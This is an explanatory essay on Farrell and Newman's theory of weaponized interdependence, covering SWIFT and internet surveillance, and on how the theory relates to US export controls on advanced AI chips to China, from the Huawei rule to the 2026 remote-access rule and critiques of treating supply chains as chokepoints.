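# Weaponized interdependence and the case for AI chip export controls

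## What Farrell and Newman's theory says

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over hubs in global economic networks to coerce, spy on or exclude others. A hub is a firm, institution or facility that handles an unusually large share of a network's exchange, such as the messaging service that most of the world's banks use. The term comes from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* in the journal *International Security*. Both are political scientists; at the time, Farrell taught at George Washington University and Newman at Georgetown University.

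The theory later entered the debate over whether the United States should keep advanced AI chips out of China. An AI chip is an advanced processor, such as those designed by the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go to certain destinations, users or uses. Farrell and Newman do not discuss AI chips in their 2019 article. They draw their evidence from banking and the internet, and they argue against an older theory about trade and peace.

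### The view it opposes

The American international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave that older theory its classic form in their book *Power and Interdependence*. They described a condition called complex interdependence, in which states are only one of many kinds of actors, issues have no fixed ranking, and military force is of little use. They accepted that a state can be pressured if it imports something vital from another state and has no ready substitute. But in their account most dependence is mutual, so a state that applies pressure also hurts itself, and power spreads among the many participants. They granted that the United States looked at first like the hub of global networks, but they thought it a mistake to infer a hub-and-spoke American empire, because other hubs were possible and the imbalance would shrink as new connections formed.

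In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume of essays on the theory, the political scientist Daniel Drezner gives a further reason why scholars were not worried. He says they knew that networks could favour one side, but few minded because that side was the United States.

Farrell and Newman dispute the prediction that the imbalance will shrink. They argue that the ordinary growth of networks creates the imbalance and then sustains it.

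### Why hubs form and why they last

Farrell and Newman use three terms from network theory. Nodes are the actors or places in a network, ties are the connections that carry money, goods or information between them, and a node's degree is the number of its ties. If power really dispersed, most nodes would have a similar degree. In the networks they discuss, a few nodes have a very high degree and the rest have a low one. It does not matter to them whether the distribution follows a power law or some other skewed curve.

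Preferential attachment is the simplest cause of hubs. A newcomer is somewhat more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties than to one with few, so small leads compound. If newcomers chose strictly in proportion to existing ties, a node with 20 ties would attract ten times as many of them as a node with two. Network effects also favor hubs, since a payment system or a social network becomes more useful to each member as others join. Learning by doing has the same effect, because central nodes have more information and more relationships, and others link to them to learn. Hubs can form this way without a government planning them, as firms pursue low costs and market power.

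Suppose 100 banks all need to send one another payment instructions. Linking every pair directly would take 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links. If each bank connects instead to one central service, or hub, 100 links are enough, and a new bank needs only one link instead of 100. But every message now passes through a single organization, so whoever controls it can see or stop any of them. Without the hub, a government that wanted to isolate one bank would have to persuade the 99 others to drop it, and to watch the traffic it would have to tap thousands of links.

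The same arithmetic makes leaving the hub hard. If ten of the banks came to distrust it, they could reach one another with 45 direct links, but they would need another 900 to keep reaching the 90 banks that stayed. A rival hub would need fewer links, but only if most of the other banks moved too, and no single bank can bring that about. Farrell and Newman call this lock-in, and they claim only that it holds in the short to medium term. They add that the hubs of the present world economy are mostly in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, because American and Western firms led the relevant technologies during the latest wave of globalization.

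### Two effects, and what they are not

Authority over a hub can give a state two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a central observer could watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalize others' use of the hub. Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it made extensive plans to use this against its enemies' economies. Germany tried to avoid dependence on British-controlled undersea cables by developing wireless.

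Farrell and Newman distinguish both effects from two more familiar sources of power. Market size lets a state bargain with access to its own customers. Bilateral dependence lets a state withhold a good that a particular partner cannot get elsewhere. Network power extends to dealings between outsiders. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The American Way of Economic War*, gives the example of a Peruvian company that wants to do business with a Malaysian one. Neither firm is American or needs to sell anything to Americans, but their money and data will probably pass through institutions that Washington has substantial control over, so it can monitor the deal or stop it. Drezner adds that a country can leave a two-sided relationship more easily than a whole network, since it only has to find one other partner.

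In practice the sources of power overlap. A government that threatens a foreign bank with the loss of American business is using market size to make a hub comply. The best way to distinguish the sources is to ask whether the target has alternatives. If it could turn to a third country and carry on much as before, the power did not come from control of the hub.

### The two conditions

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs more than just having a hub to weaponize interdependence. They set two conditions, and what a state can do depends on the combination of the two.

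The state needs jurisdiction, meaning the physical or legal authority to give the hub orders. It also needs domestic institutions that can use that authority. Its agencies must have the expertise and legal powers to issue the orders, and no law or strong norm can forbid them. In a 2020 interview with The Wilson Quarterly, *Panopticons and Chokepoints*, Newman pointed out that China and Japan have big markets but in many areas still lacked the leverage over networks that the United States has. The European Union's ability to meet the second condition varies by field. Its privacy laws make it harder for European governments to exploit data held by internet firms, and its scattered financial regulators have struggled to use the banking hubs on its soil. But its data protection regulators are strong, so in that field it can impose its rules on companies abroad.

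| Position of the state | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over the hub, and institutions fit for both uses | Both effects |
| Jurisdiction, but institutions or norms that permit only one use | That effect alone |
| Jurisdiction, but weak or divided institutions | Little or no use of either effect |
| Jurisdiction over the key hubs divided among a few states | Either effect may require those states to act together |
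| No jurisdiction over any hub | Neither effect, though the state may still disrupt others |

### SWIFT: both effects, with Europe's help

The article's main case is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. Before SWIFT, banks relied on public telegraph and telex lines that were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the New York bank that later became Citibank built its own messaging system. Competitors on both sides of the Atlantic feared having to depend on it, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and must open its network more widely. This led still more institutions to rely on it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200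 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena the data, and SWIFT gave way. It was in a weak position to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist money. European politicians protested when the programme became public, but the EU then quietly accepted it in return for a share of the findings.

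Iran's removal from SWIFT is an example of the chokepoint effect. About 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In February 2012, a US Senate committee approved language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving them. In March, the EU barred messaging services from dealing with the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. This cut Iran's major banks, including the central bank, off from the international payment system. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

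Up to this point the case fits the theory, since two jurisdictions acting together produced both effects. The events of 2018 fit less well. The United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened to reimpose the SWIFT restrictions, and the EU resisted. Based on their theory, Farrell and Newman had expected SWIFT to exclude Iranian institutions only while the United States and the EU agreed. SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions anyway, and said publicly that it did so for the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman write that the politics had become "more complex". One could go further and say that jurisdiction comes in degrees, and that a state able to punish a hub has some authority over it wherever it is headquartered.

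The political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2023) draws a different lesson in *Weaponized Plumbing*. He argues that SWIFT's founders chose Belgium to keep the system out of American hands, and that Washington got the data through a diplomatic bargain in which Europe received intelligence that its own privacy laws kept it from collecting. He sees the case as one of diplomacy as much as network power. This seems partly right. The bargain mattered, but the subpoenas and the Virginia data centre came before it and gave Washington much of its bargaining position.

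Pelc also points to a problem with the Iranian success. When the Obama administration lifted its sanctions, European banks stayed away because they feared that Washington would reimpose them, as it soon did. Coercion uses a threat or penalty to change what the target does, so it works only if the target believes that complying will bring relief. Denial doesn't depend on that belief, because it only withholds a capability from a rival.

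### The internet: surveillance without exclusion

Commerce centralized even the internet, which its designers meant to have no centre and to route around blockages. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the internet traffic between continents. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of them near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of South Asia and the Middle East lost their connections. Exchange points in large cities handle most domestic traffic in the United States and Europe. A few American companies came to dominate online services, and Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in Northern Virginia.

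The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, made full use of the country's position in the network. The PRISM programme let the government compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. The government also had telecommunications companies such as AT&T copy traffic in bulk from the cables. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called it "a home game for us". European allies also spied, but they lacked the same position in the network and depended heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

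Yet the US government largely refrained from cutting anyone off. Farrell and Newman give two reasons. American law committed the government to leaving online business alone, so officials had few ways to order companies to exclude a country. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet helped American commerce and the spread of democracy. When an official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during the 2009 Iranian protests, the request caused controversy, and officials did not publicly repeat it.

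Comparing the two cases is useful because American market size and military strength were the same in both, so they cannot explain the difference. But the government had two reasons for restraint in the internet case, so it is unclear how much the institutions mattered and how much the government simply did not want to exclude anyone. Both networks were also highly centralized, so the comparison tests the claim about institutions better than the claim about structure. A better test of structure would be a third case in which a state with able institutions failed because it lacked a hub. Farrell and Newman fairly call their exercise a "plausibility probe".

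The article does not test its theory on supply chains in the same way. It mentions them several times, gives some anecdotal evidence in a footnote, and cites unpublished research that found similar patterns in some of them. Whether chipmaking fits the theory is disputed.

### Limits, and the cost of use

Farrell and Newman recognize that some markets have no hub. Oil has many sellers and buyers and no single point of control, so they do not expect anyone to weaponize it in this way. Some industries have never become international. A hub's owner also has less to monitor or cut off when a state trades little with the world or has made itself largely self-sufficient. Drezner warns against stretching the concept, since commentators have called almost everything "weaponized". He also suggests that this kind of power is more fragile where a new technology could displace the network, and more durable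 where the technology requires huge fixed investment.

Farrell and Newman also warn that exploiting a hub carries risks for the state that does it, because other states begin to think strategically about networks too. Those states may withdraw, look for hubs of their own to use in return, or rebuild the network so that it no longer passes through hostile territory. Farrell and Newman saw early signs of this in Russian interest in alternative payment systems after Western threats over SWIFT, and in China's reconsideration of its reliance on foreign chips after the United States moved against the telecommunications company ZTE. But they thought allies were the greater danger, because European states hold many of the remaining hubs or could credibly build replacements. By 2018, some European politicians were discussing payment channels beyond American reach.

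Farrell and Newman's theory does not include a timescale for states leaving a network. It holds that states stay until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits, but Farrell and Newman expressly decline to predict what strategies rivals will choose. This makes the argument a little too easy to defend, because a target's staying can be attributed to lock-in and its leaving to disadvantages that must have passed the threshold. Turning the warning into a forecast for a particular industry requires separate evidence on what it costs to build an alternative.

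### What *Underground Empire* adds

Four years later, Farrell and Newman (2023) retold the theory as a history for general readers in *Underground Empire*. Much of the book explains how the United States gained its position without seeking it. Private companies built the networks for profit and laid new routes on top of old ones, which already ran to America. By 2002, the National Security Agency estimated, less than 1 percent of internet bandwidth between world regions bypassed the country. After September 2001, officials learned to use this position, one emergency at a time. Measures against terrorists became precedents for measures against North Korea and Iran, and by the Trump years the United States was also targeting core assets of a great power, including the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

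Farrell and Newman are also more worried in the book than in the article. They describe a spiral in which each use of the networks invites retaliation and companies are caught between governments, and they compare America's economic weapons to a nuclear arsenal. They ask for restraint and for agreed rules between adversaries, modeled on Cold War talks with the Soviet Union. They even imagine a "commonwealth" in which Washington uses the same powers against polluters and tax havens. E-International Relations' *Review* (2025) stresses that the book predicts slow erosion rather than imminent collapse, and takes from it the complaint that Washington launches export controls "without a clear theory of victory". Pelc calls this a kind of power that shrinks whenever its owner uses it, though he doubts that the networks' users have a better alternative, since the dollar remained the global currency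 and foreign banks seemed unlikely to adopt China's version of SWIFT.

The 2019 cases concern networks that carry messages. *Underground Empire* also counts intellectual property and technical expertise among the sources of American control, an addition that is important for chips. It notes that American companies kept key parts of chip design at home when the production of complex semiconductors moved to Asia. Newman and Farrell's summary of the book lists TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Apple and others, among the few firms whose dominance has created chokepoints. But TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, so American jurisdiction over them cannot rest on territory, as it did with the data centre in Virginia. It has to come from what the factories need from American companies.

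## How the theory became an argument for controlling AI chips

Producing an AI chip takes several stages, and in most of them one or two companies do nearly all of the advanced work.

| Stage | What happens | Leading firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Engineers lay out and test a chip on a computer | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Chip design | A company draws up the processor | Nvidia | United States |
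| Manufacturing equipment | Machines print, deposit and etch the circuits | ASML; Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Netherlands; United States |
| Foundry | A factory turns the design into chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix | South Korea |

Nvidia designs its processors with American software, but TSMC manufactures them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips for others to sell. It builds each chip in layers on a silicon wafer and prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML sells. The light sources in those machines come from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The finished processor is then packaged beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

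No country has the whole semiconductor supply chain. American industry contributed 39 percent of its total value and Chinese firms 6 percent, according to *Chokepoints* (2025), a book by former State Department official Edward Fishman that The Wire China excerpted. The American contribution includes software and tools that a foundry can't easily do without, which gave the US government leverage over foreign factories.

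### How Washington reached a factory in Taiwan

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which barred American companies from exporting to Huawei without a licence. According to Fishman, this hardly hurt Huawei and instead hurt the American firms that had kept their factories at home. Suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could still sell to Huawei, as could American chipmakers that had moved their manufacturing abroad.

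Commerce officials and lobbyists for the American chip industry then turned to a little-known policy from 1959, the foreign direct product rule. It extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In simplified form it works like this:

1. US export law covers American goods wherever they go, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content.
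2. A chip from a Taiwanese factory contains little American content by value, so it usually falls below that limit.
3. Under the foreign direct product rule the share of content doesn't matter. It is enough that the chip is the product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on specified American equipment.
4. If such a chip is going to a destination or customer that the rule names, the seller needs a US licence, even when neither the seller nor the buyer is American.
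5. A foreign company that sells without a licence risks penalties, including the loss of the American technology it depends on.

On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department applied a version of the rule to Huawei. Huawei was TSMC's second-biggest customer after Apple and accounted for more than 15 percent of its revenue, by Fishman's figures. But TSMC couldn't run its factories without American software and machine tools, and it could no longer buy US technology while selling to Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

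The new rule also helped change British policy. Britain had decided to let Huawei help build its 5G mobile network, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson had rebuffed a personal appeal from President Trump. Within days of the rule, his government began an emergency review because it was unclear how well Huawei's products would work without high-end chips. In July it barred the company from the network. The rule was probably not the only cause, since Fishman also gives weight to the security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in the meantime.

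In the theory's terms, the rule gave Washington jurisdiction outside U.S. territory, much as its threats over SWIFT had in 2018. The threat to TSMC was more specific, because the United States could withhold the tools that made TSMC a hub.

### Who got the idea from whom

The historian Chris Miller reports in *Chip War* (2022) that a senior official in the first Trump administration liked the idea of weaponized interdependence and called it a "beautiful thing". The official had in effect treated a warning as a guide to policy. Farrell has since written that the quotation suggests his and Newman's ideas "played some role" in the administration's thinking. He adds that the official either hadn't read their conclusion, where they predicted that targets would reshape networks in response, or hadn't thought it important.

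A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books credits Farrell and Newman with first proposing extraterritorial control of American intellectual property to restrict China's access to semiconductor know-how. This is hard to accept, because their 2019 article contains no such proposal and the legal instrument was already sixty years old when the article appeared.

Another, simpler explanation for the Huawei rule is that it followed the approach of earlier sanctions on Iran. In the 2000s, the Treasury official Stuart Levey persuaded most of the world's largest banks to drop Iran by warning them that they risked breaking US law if they handled its money. Later sanctions made foreign firms choose between doing business with America and doing business with Iran. Fishman describes the Huawei rule as the same logic applied to chip factories instead of banks, with Commerce in Treasury's role. Farrell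 and Newman had drawn their theory from the same campaign against Iran, which partly explains why the theory and the rule resemble each other.

Officials also feared that China would get a hub of its own. Attorney General William Barr argued that if Huawei became the backbone of the next internet, Beijing would gain leverage that made American sanctions look weak. This closely matches what the theory would predict about a dominant network supplier. But Barr could have reached the same conclusion from intelligence briefings without knowing the theory, and the FBI had recently briefed the White House on Huawei equipment near American nuclear sites.

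A second line of thought dealt with AI from the beginning. In 2020 Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published a series of papers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for the stages of chipmaking at which China depended most on the United States and its allies. In *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024), Ansgar Baums writes that, as far as he knows, the chokepoint idea in chip policy began with these papers. He also finds it in the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which was led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The report mentions "choke points" 14 times and identifies manufacturing equipment as the best one for export controls. Khan later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council.

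Baums, a critic, complains that the Commission had no member from the semiconductor industry and that nobody tested the idea before it became policy. His account of the idea's origins still seems sound, and it separates two meanings of "chokepoint" that later debate conflated. Flynn and Khan used the word for a product that China could not make or easily replace, while Farrell and Newman used it for a position in a network through which other people's dealings had to pass.

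The theory described the policy more than it guided it. One anonymous official is thin evidence of influence, and the documented work on AI chips came from CSET and the Commission. Farrell and Newman titled their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, which doesn't suggest that they saw a government carrying out their plan. The theory did supply a name for such measures and a general reason to believe they could work. By 2025, supporters regarded the chip controls as a prime example of weaponized interdependence, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares them with Cold War export controls.

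### The case for the October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, extended this approach from one company to a whole country by restricting China's access to advanced computing. The bureau's summary in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rule covered advanced computing chips, goods containing them, semiconductor manufacturing items and supercomputers. The rule also restricted how American citizens and companies could help Chinese chipmakers. Farrell and Newman quote Kevin Wolf, who ran the export control system from 2010 to 2017, as saying that foreign dependence on American equipment brought every such chip "on the planet" under US control.

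Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This went beyond the Commission's goal of a lead of at least two generations.

Officials never published their reasoning as a single argument. Reconstructed from Sullivan's speech and from later accounts, it runs roughly as follows:

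1. AI may soon give the country that leads in it major military and economic advantages. *(A belief about AI.)*
2. The strongest AI models require very large numbers of advanced chips. *(A belief about AI.)*
3. A few firms dominate the making of those chips, and China cannot replace them quickly. *(From the theory: hubs and lock-in.)*
4. The United States, alone or with its allies, has authority over those firms and agencies able to use it. *(From the theory, as its two conditions.)*
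5. In a technology this important, a lead of fixed size is not enough. *(A belief about AI and chips.)*
6. The gains from a larger lead outweigh the lost exports, the damage to relations with China and the leverage that disappears once China makes its own chips. *(A judgement that depends on the first premise.)*

Conclusion: the United States should deny China advanced AI chips and the means to make them.

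Premises 3 and 4 would hold equally well for a network carrying bank messages or airline bookings. They show that denial is possible, but not why anyone would want it. The reason comes from the premises about AI, and premise 6 depends heavily on timing. If a decisive advantage is five years away, it matters little that China will have good chips of its own in fifteen. If the advantage is distant or never comes, Washington has used up its leverage for a temporary gain. If anything, the theory would count against premise 6, since Farrell and Newman had warned that using a hub encourages others to escape it.

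The argument is also about denial rather than coercion, a change Fishman dates to the first Trump administration. Obama's officials had used economic pressure to change Iran's and Russia's behavior, and were prepared to lift it in return. Trump's officials expected no change from Xi Jinping and made little effort to offer him a way to end the pressure. Matt Pottinger, who led China policy on Trump's National Security Council, said America had "massive leverage" and should use it while it still could. If a government thinks its leverage is shrinking anyway, it has less reason to hold back to preserve it.

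### The bet on AGI

Farrell sums up the outlook behind the controls in four claims: competition between the United States and China matters more than anything else; artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is very close; whoever reaches it first is likely to win; and America's big advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI. He first gave this summary in January 2025 and repeated it that August in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter. He names Sullivan, Pottinger and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among those who accepted this outlook.

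Only the last of the four claims has much to do with Farrell's own theory. He quotes the China scholar Graham Webster, who interviewed former Biden officials and found that some thought AGI or a self-improving AI system could arrive soon. Farrell surmises that the self-improving system was the most important part of the bet, because an AI that could improve itself and speed up research in other fields would make any loss of leverage over China trivial. Webster also stresses the role of CSET, where arguments about the importance of AGI came together with detailed studies of the chip supply chain.

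Farrell did not believe that AGI was close, and he suspected that future technologies would be much harder to control than Sullivan and others supposed. He also shared the writer Dan Wang's worry that China was building the physical technologies of the future, such as renewable energy, while America was preoccupied with virtual ones. By August 2025 even Schmidt, who had recently predicted AI at the level of top scientists by the end of the decade, wrote in the New York Times that the timing of AGI was uncertain. Farrell concluded that the grand strategy was "in tatters".

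Defenders of the controls can reply that their case never depended on AGI. Miller argued in December 2025, in an article summarized in *Trump's Nvidia Chip Decision Lands Hard* (2025), that letting China have advanced chips endangers both national security and the American AI industry. Neither danger requires AI that can do everything a person can. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also justifies its newest controls without AGI, citing the help that advanced models could give to weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This weaker premise is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the controls, because if AI is merely a very useful military technology, the costs in premise 6 are no longer trivial and officials have to weigh them properly.

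Events since August 2025 have favoured the defenders on how quickly AI would advance. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. They do not yet improve themselves without people, but an official's expectation in 2022 that such a system would arrive within a few years no longer seems far-fetched. This progress does not settle Farrell's other doubt, because chip controls can fail to determine who has AI even if it advances quickly.

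### From selling chips to renting them

The controls have expanded mostly in response to Chinese companies getting around them. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced AI chips even at their sites in other countries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this requirement in May 2026. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. After that, American controls applied in some way to every stage of the chip supply chain.

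The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious step. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with compliance due from May 15. The rule made an exception for 18 allies and partners. It also controlled the weights of some closed AI models, which are the learned numbers that make a model work. Allies and industry protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

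The regulation that carried out the rescission also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Singapore when they could not buy them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

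Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

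The rule also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An advanced logic chip made by a foundry is already presumed to be a controlled chip meant for data centres unless the foundry can show otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country to which chip exports need a licence.

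The BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it. BIS had dated its announcement November 15 and filed the text for public inspection the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives January 19, 2027 as the deadline for comments. Data centres that already served the affected customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

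Washington threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include import restrictions. Those restrictions rely on ordinary market power, which suggests that control over the chips is not always enough to make governments help. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that he had never seen such a thing. This also fits poorly with the theory's second condition, since the agency with the most experience of export controls did not write a major one.

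### Watching the chips

Discussion of chip controls mostly concerns the chokepoint effect, but the panopticon effect also applies. In 2021, during a global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked TSMC and others to "voluntarily" share data on inventories and demand. Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if they didn't comply, she would have no choice but to compel them. Farrell and Newman point out in *Underground Empire* that the data would have exposed the business of TSMC's customers as well as its own.

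Export licensing now routinely produces such information. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China, requires applicants to give BIS certifications and supporting data. A January 2025 due diligence rule made foundries check whose designs they were making. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to look into who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Stan, reporting for The Next Web, says the exemption for American companies in the five countries depends on monthly reports.

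SWIFT's records stay up to date because banks send messages through it every day. But once a chip made by TSMC is sold, neither TSMC nor Nvidia can necessarily tell where it is. The government has to ask for that information, and smugglers can lie on the forms.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is for a server at a known place to send the chip a coded request and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. But if a chip that should be in Singapore never replies quickly to a server there, inspectors would have a reason to visit. Location verification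 would let the US government keep tracking chips after they are sold, which is closer to the panopticon effect at SWIFT than anything in a licence application. It would also give foreign buyers a new reason to prefer non-American chips.

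## Does the chip supply chain work as the theory requires?

Farrell and Newman built their theory on information networks and left it largely untested on supply chains. Unlike a bank, which cannot stockpile payment messages, a Chinese chipmaker can buy the machines it will need next year before a ban takes effect, and it may eventually learn to build its own. Most objections to treating chips as a case of weaponized interdependence start from this difference.

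### Goods can be stored, copied and replaced

In *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, Douglas Fuller (2024) accepts that the theory fits SWIFT and the internet but thinks it fits physical goods less well. For goods, he defines a chokepoint as an input the target needs to continue a task, so the lack of a substitute matters more than a central position in the trade network. He also finds the theory underdeveloped on how long chokepoints last, and draws on research into value chains, the sequences of specialized firms that turn inputs into a finished product.

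Fuller, of Copenhagen Business School, studied chip design software and manufacturing equipment, the two inputs that Washington tried to use against Huawei. He expects a chokepoint to last if the supplier and its customers depend on shared knowledge that outsiders cannot easily get, or if many other firms build on the supplier's product. He concedes that this method predicts well only in some industries.

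Mark Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls* compares the same two inputs to show that market share is a poor measure of leverage. American firms and technology account for over 90 percent of the market for design software and about 90 percent in several categories of deposition machines, which lay thin films on a wafer. If market share measured leverage, Washington would have had similar power over Huawei, which needed the software, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, which needed the machines. But Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, to 636 billion yuan. SMIC's quarterly revenue rose from 5.8 billion to 13 billion yuan between the third quarters of 2019 and 2022, and its operating profit rose almost tenfold.

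Dallas attributes the contrast to how suppliers deliver each product. Design software comes as a short-term licence that the seller can end at once. A chipmaking machine stays in the customer's factory, so SMIC could keep using the ones it had even if their makers refused repairs and new orders. SMIC learned to make 7-nanometre chips, at high cost, on equipment better suited to 28-nanometre ones (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Dallas expects the two firms' fortunes to reverse in the long run, because Huawei can move into other products while SMIC's older machines cannot get past about 5 nanometres.

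The comparison is loose. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories as well as to software, so software licences alone cannot explain its fall. SMIC gained partly because Huawei and other Chinese firms had to buy from it, and its sales grew during a worldwide chip shortage. But the two cases show that a 90 percent market share can have very different effects.

Some inputs to chipmaking do behave like a network. Huawei might have pirated the design software, but foundries revise the files that describe their manufacturing process, sometimes every month, and check the software licence each time. A design made on a stolen copy would soon be obsolete. The software's value depends on a continuing relationship with the foundry, which no one can stockpile. Even so, *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites interviews with students at Tsinghua University who get American design software through back channels or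 special licences.

Dallas also warns of "mirage" chokepoints, which block an input but not the goal it serves. For example, when Huawei could not get 7-nanometre chips for its 5G base stations, it built them with 28-nanometre ones. Such substitution works less well for AI. A base station has a fixed job, so an older chip that can do that job removes most of the harm of losing the newer one. An AI developer can always use more computing power to train a larger model or run more experiments, so worse chips continue to limit what it can do.

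The best reply to the value chain objection is that China has to replace every missing input, while its opponents need to withhold only one. A country with enough machines to make 100,000 AI chips a year but enough memory for 20,000 can finish only 20,000. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that the production network behind Taiwan's TSMC is so complex that China is highly unlikely to bypass it completely. But the reply works only if every outside supplier of the scarce input refuses to sell to China.

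### Allied firms that want Chinese customers

Many of those suppliers are outside the United States. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) argues that the chip industry shows why countries cannot easily weaponize interdependence, especially in supply chains. Emily Kilcrease warned in War on the Rocks (2023) that foreign firms would have a strong commercial reason to replace American sales to China unless their governments adopted similar controls.

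In *A Chip War Made in Germany?*, Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024) looked for this behavior in Germany. They identified 11 firms in parts of the supply chain where China had little or no capacity, and examined three closely.

| Firm | Product | Tie to the United States | China's share of sales | Response to US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Gases and chemicals | 64% of long-term assets | 13% | Invested in a new Chinese site and planned to buy fewer American materials |
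| Siemens | Design software | 43% of long-term assets | 12% | Kept two Chinese distributors until Washington blacklisted them |
| SÜSS MicroTec | Chipmaking tools | 15% of invested capital, plus reliance on US technology | About a third | Expanded in Taiwan and sought substitutes for American suppliers |

Germann and colleagues point to the car industry to explain this resistance. All three firms supply Infineon, a German maker of automotive chips that earns 32 percent of its revenue in China. Infineon in turn supplies a car industry with large investments in China that Beijing could punish. Direct sales to China do not explain the resistance very well. In 2022 Germany sent about 26 percent of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, compared with 29 percent for Japan and 51 percent for South Korea, where firms had been more willing to comply.

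This explanation is plausible, but evidence from three firms is not enough to establish it. The researchers mapped the commercial links between the companies but did not show that managers at Merck or Siemens considered carmakers when making their decisions.

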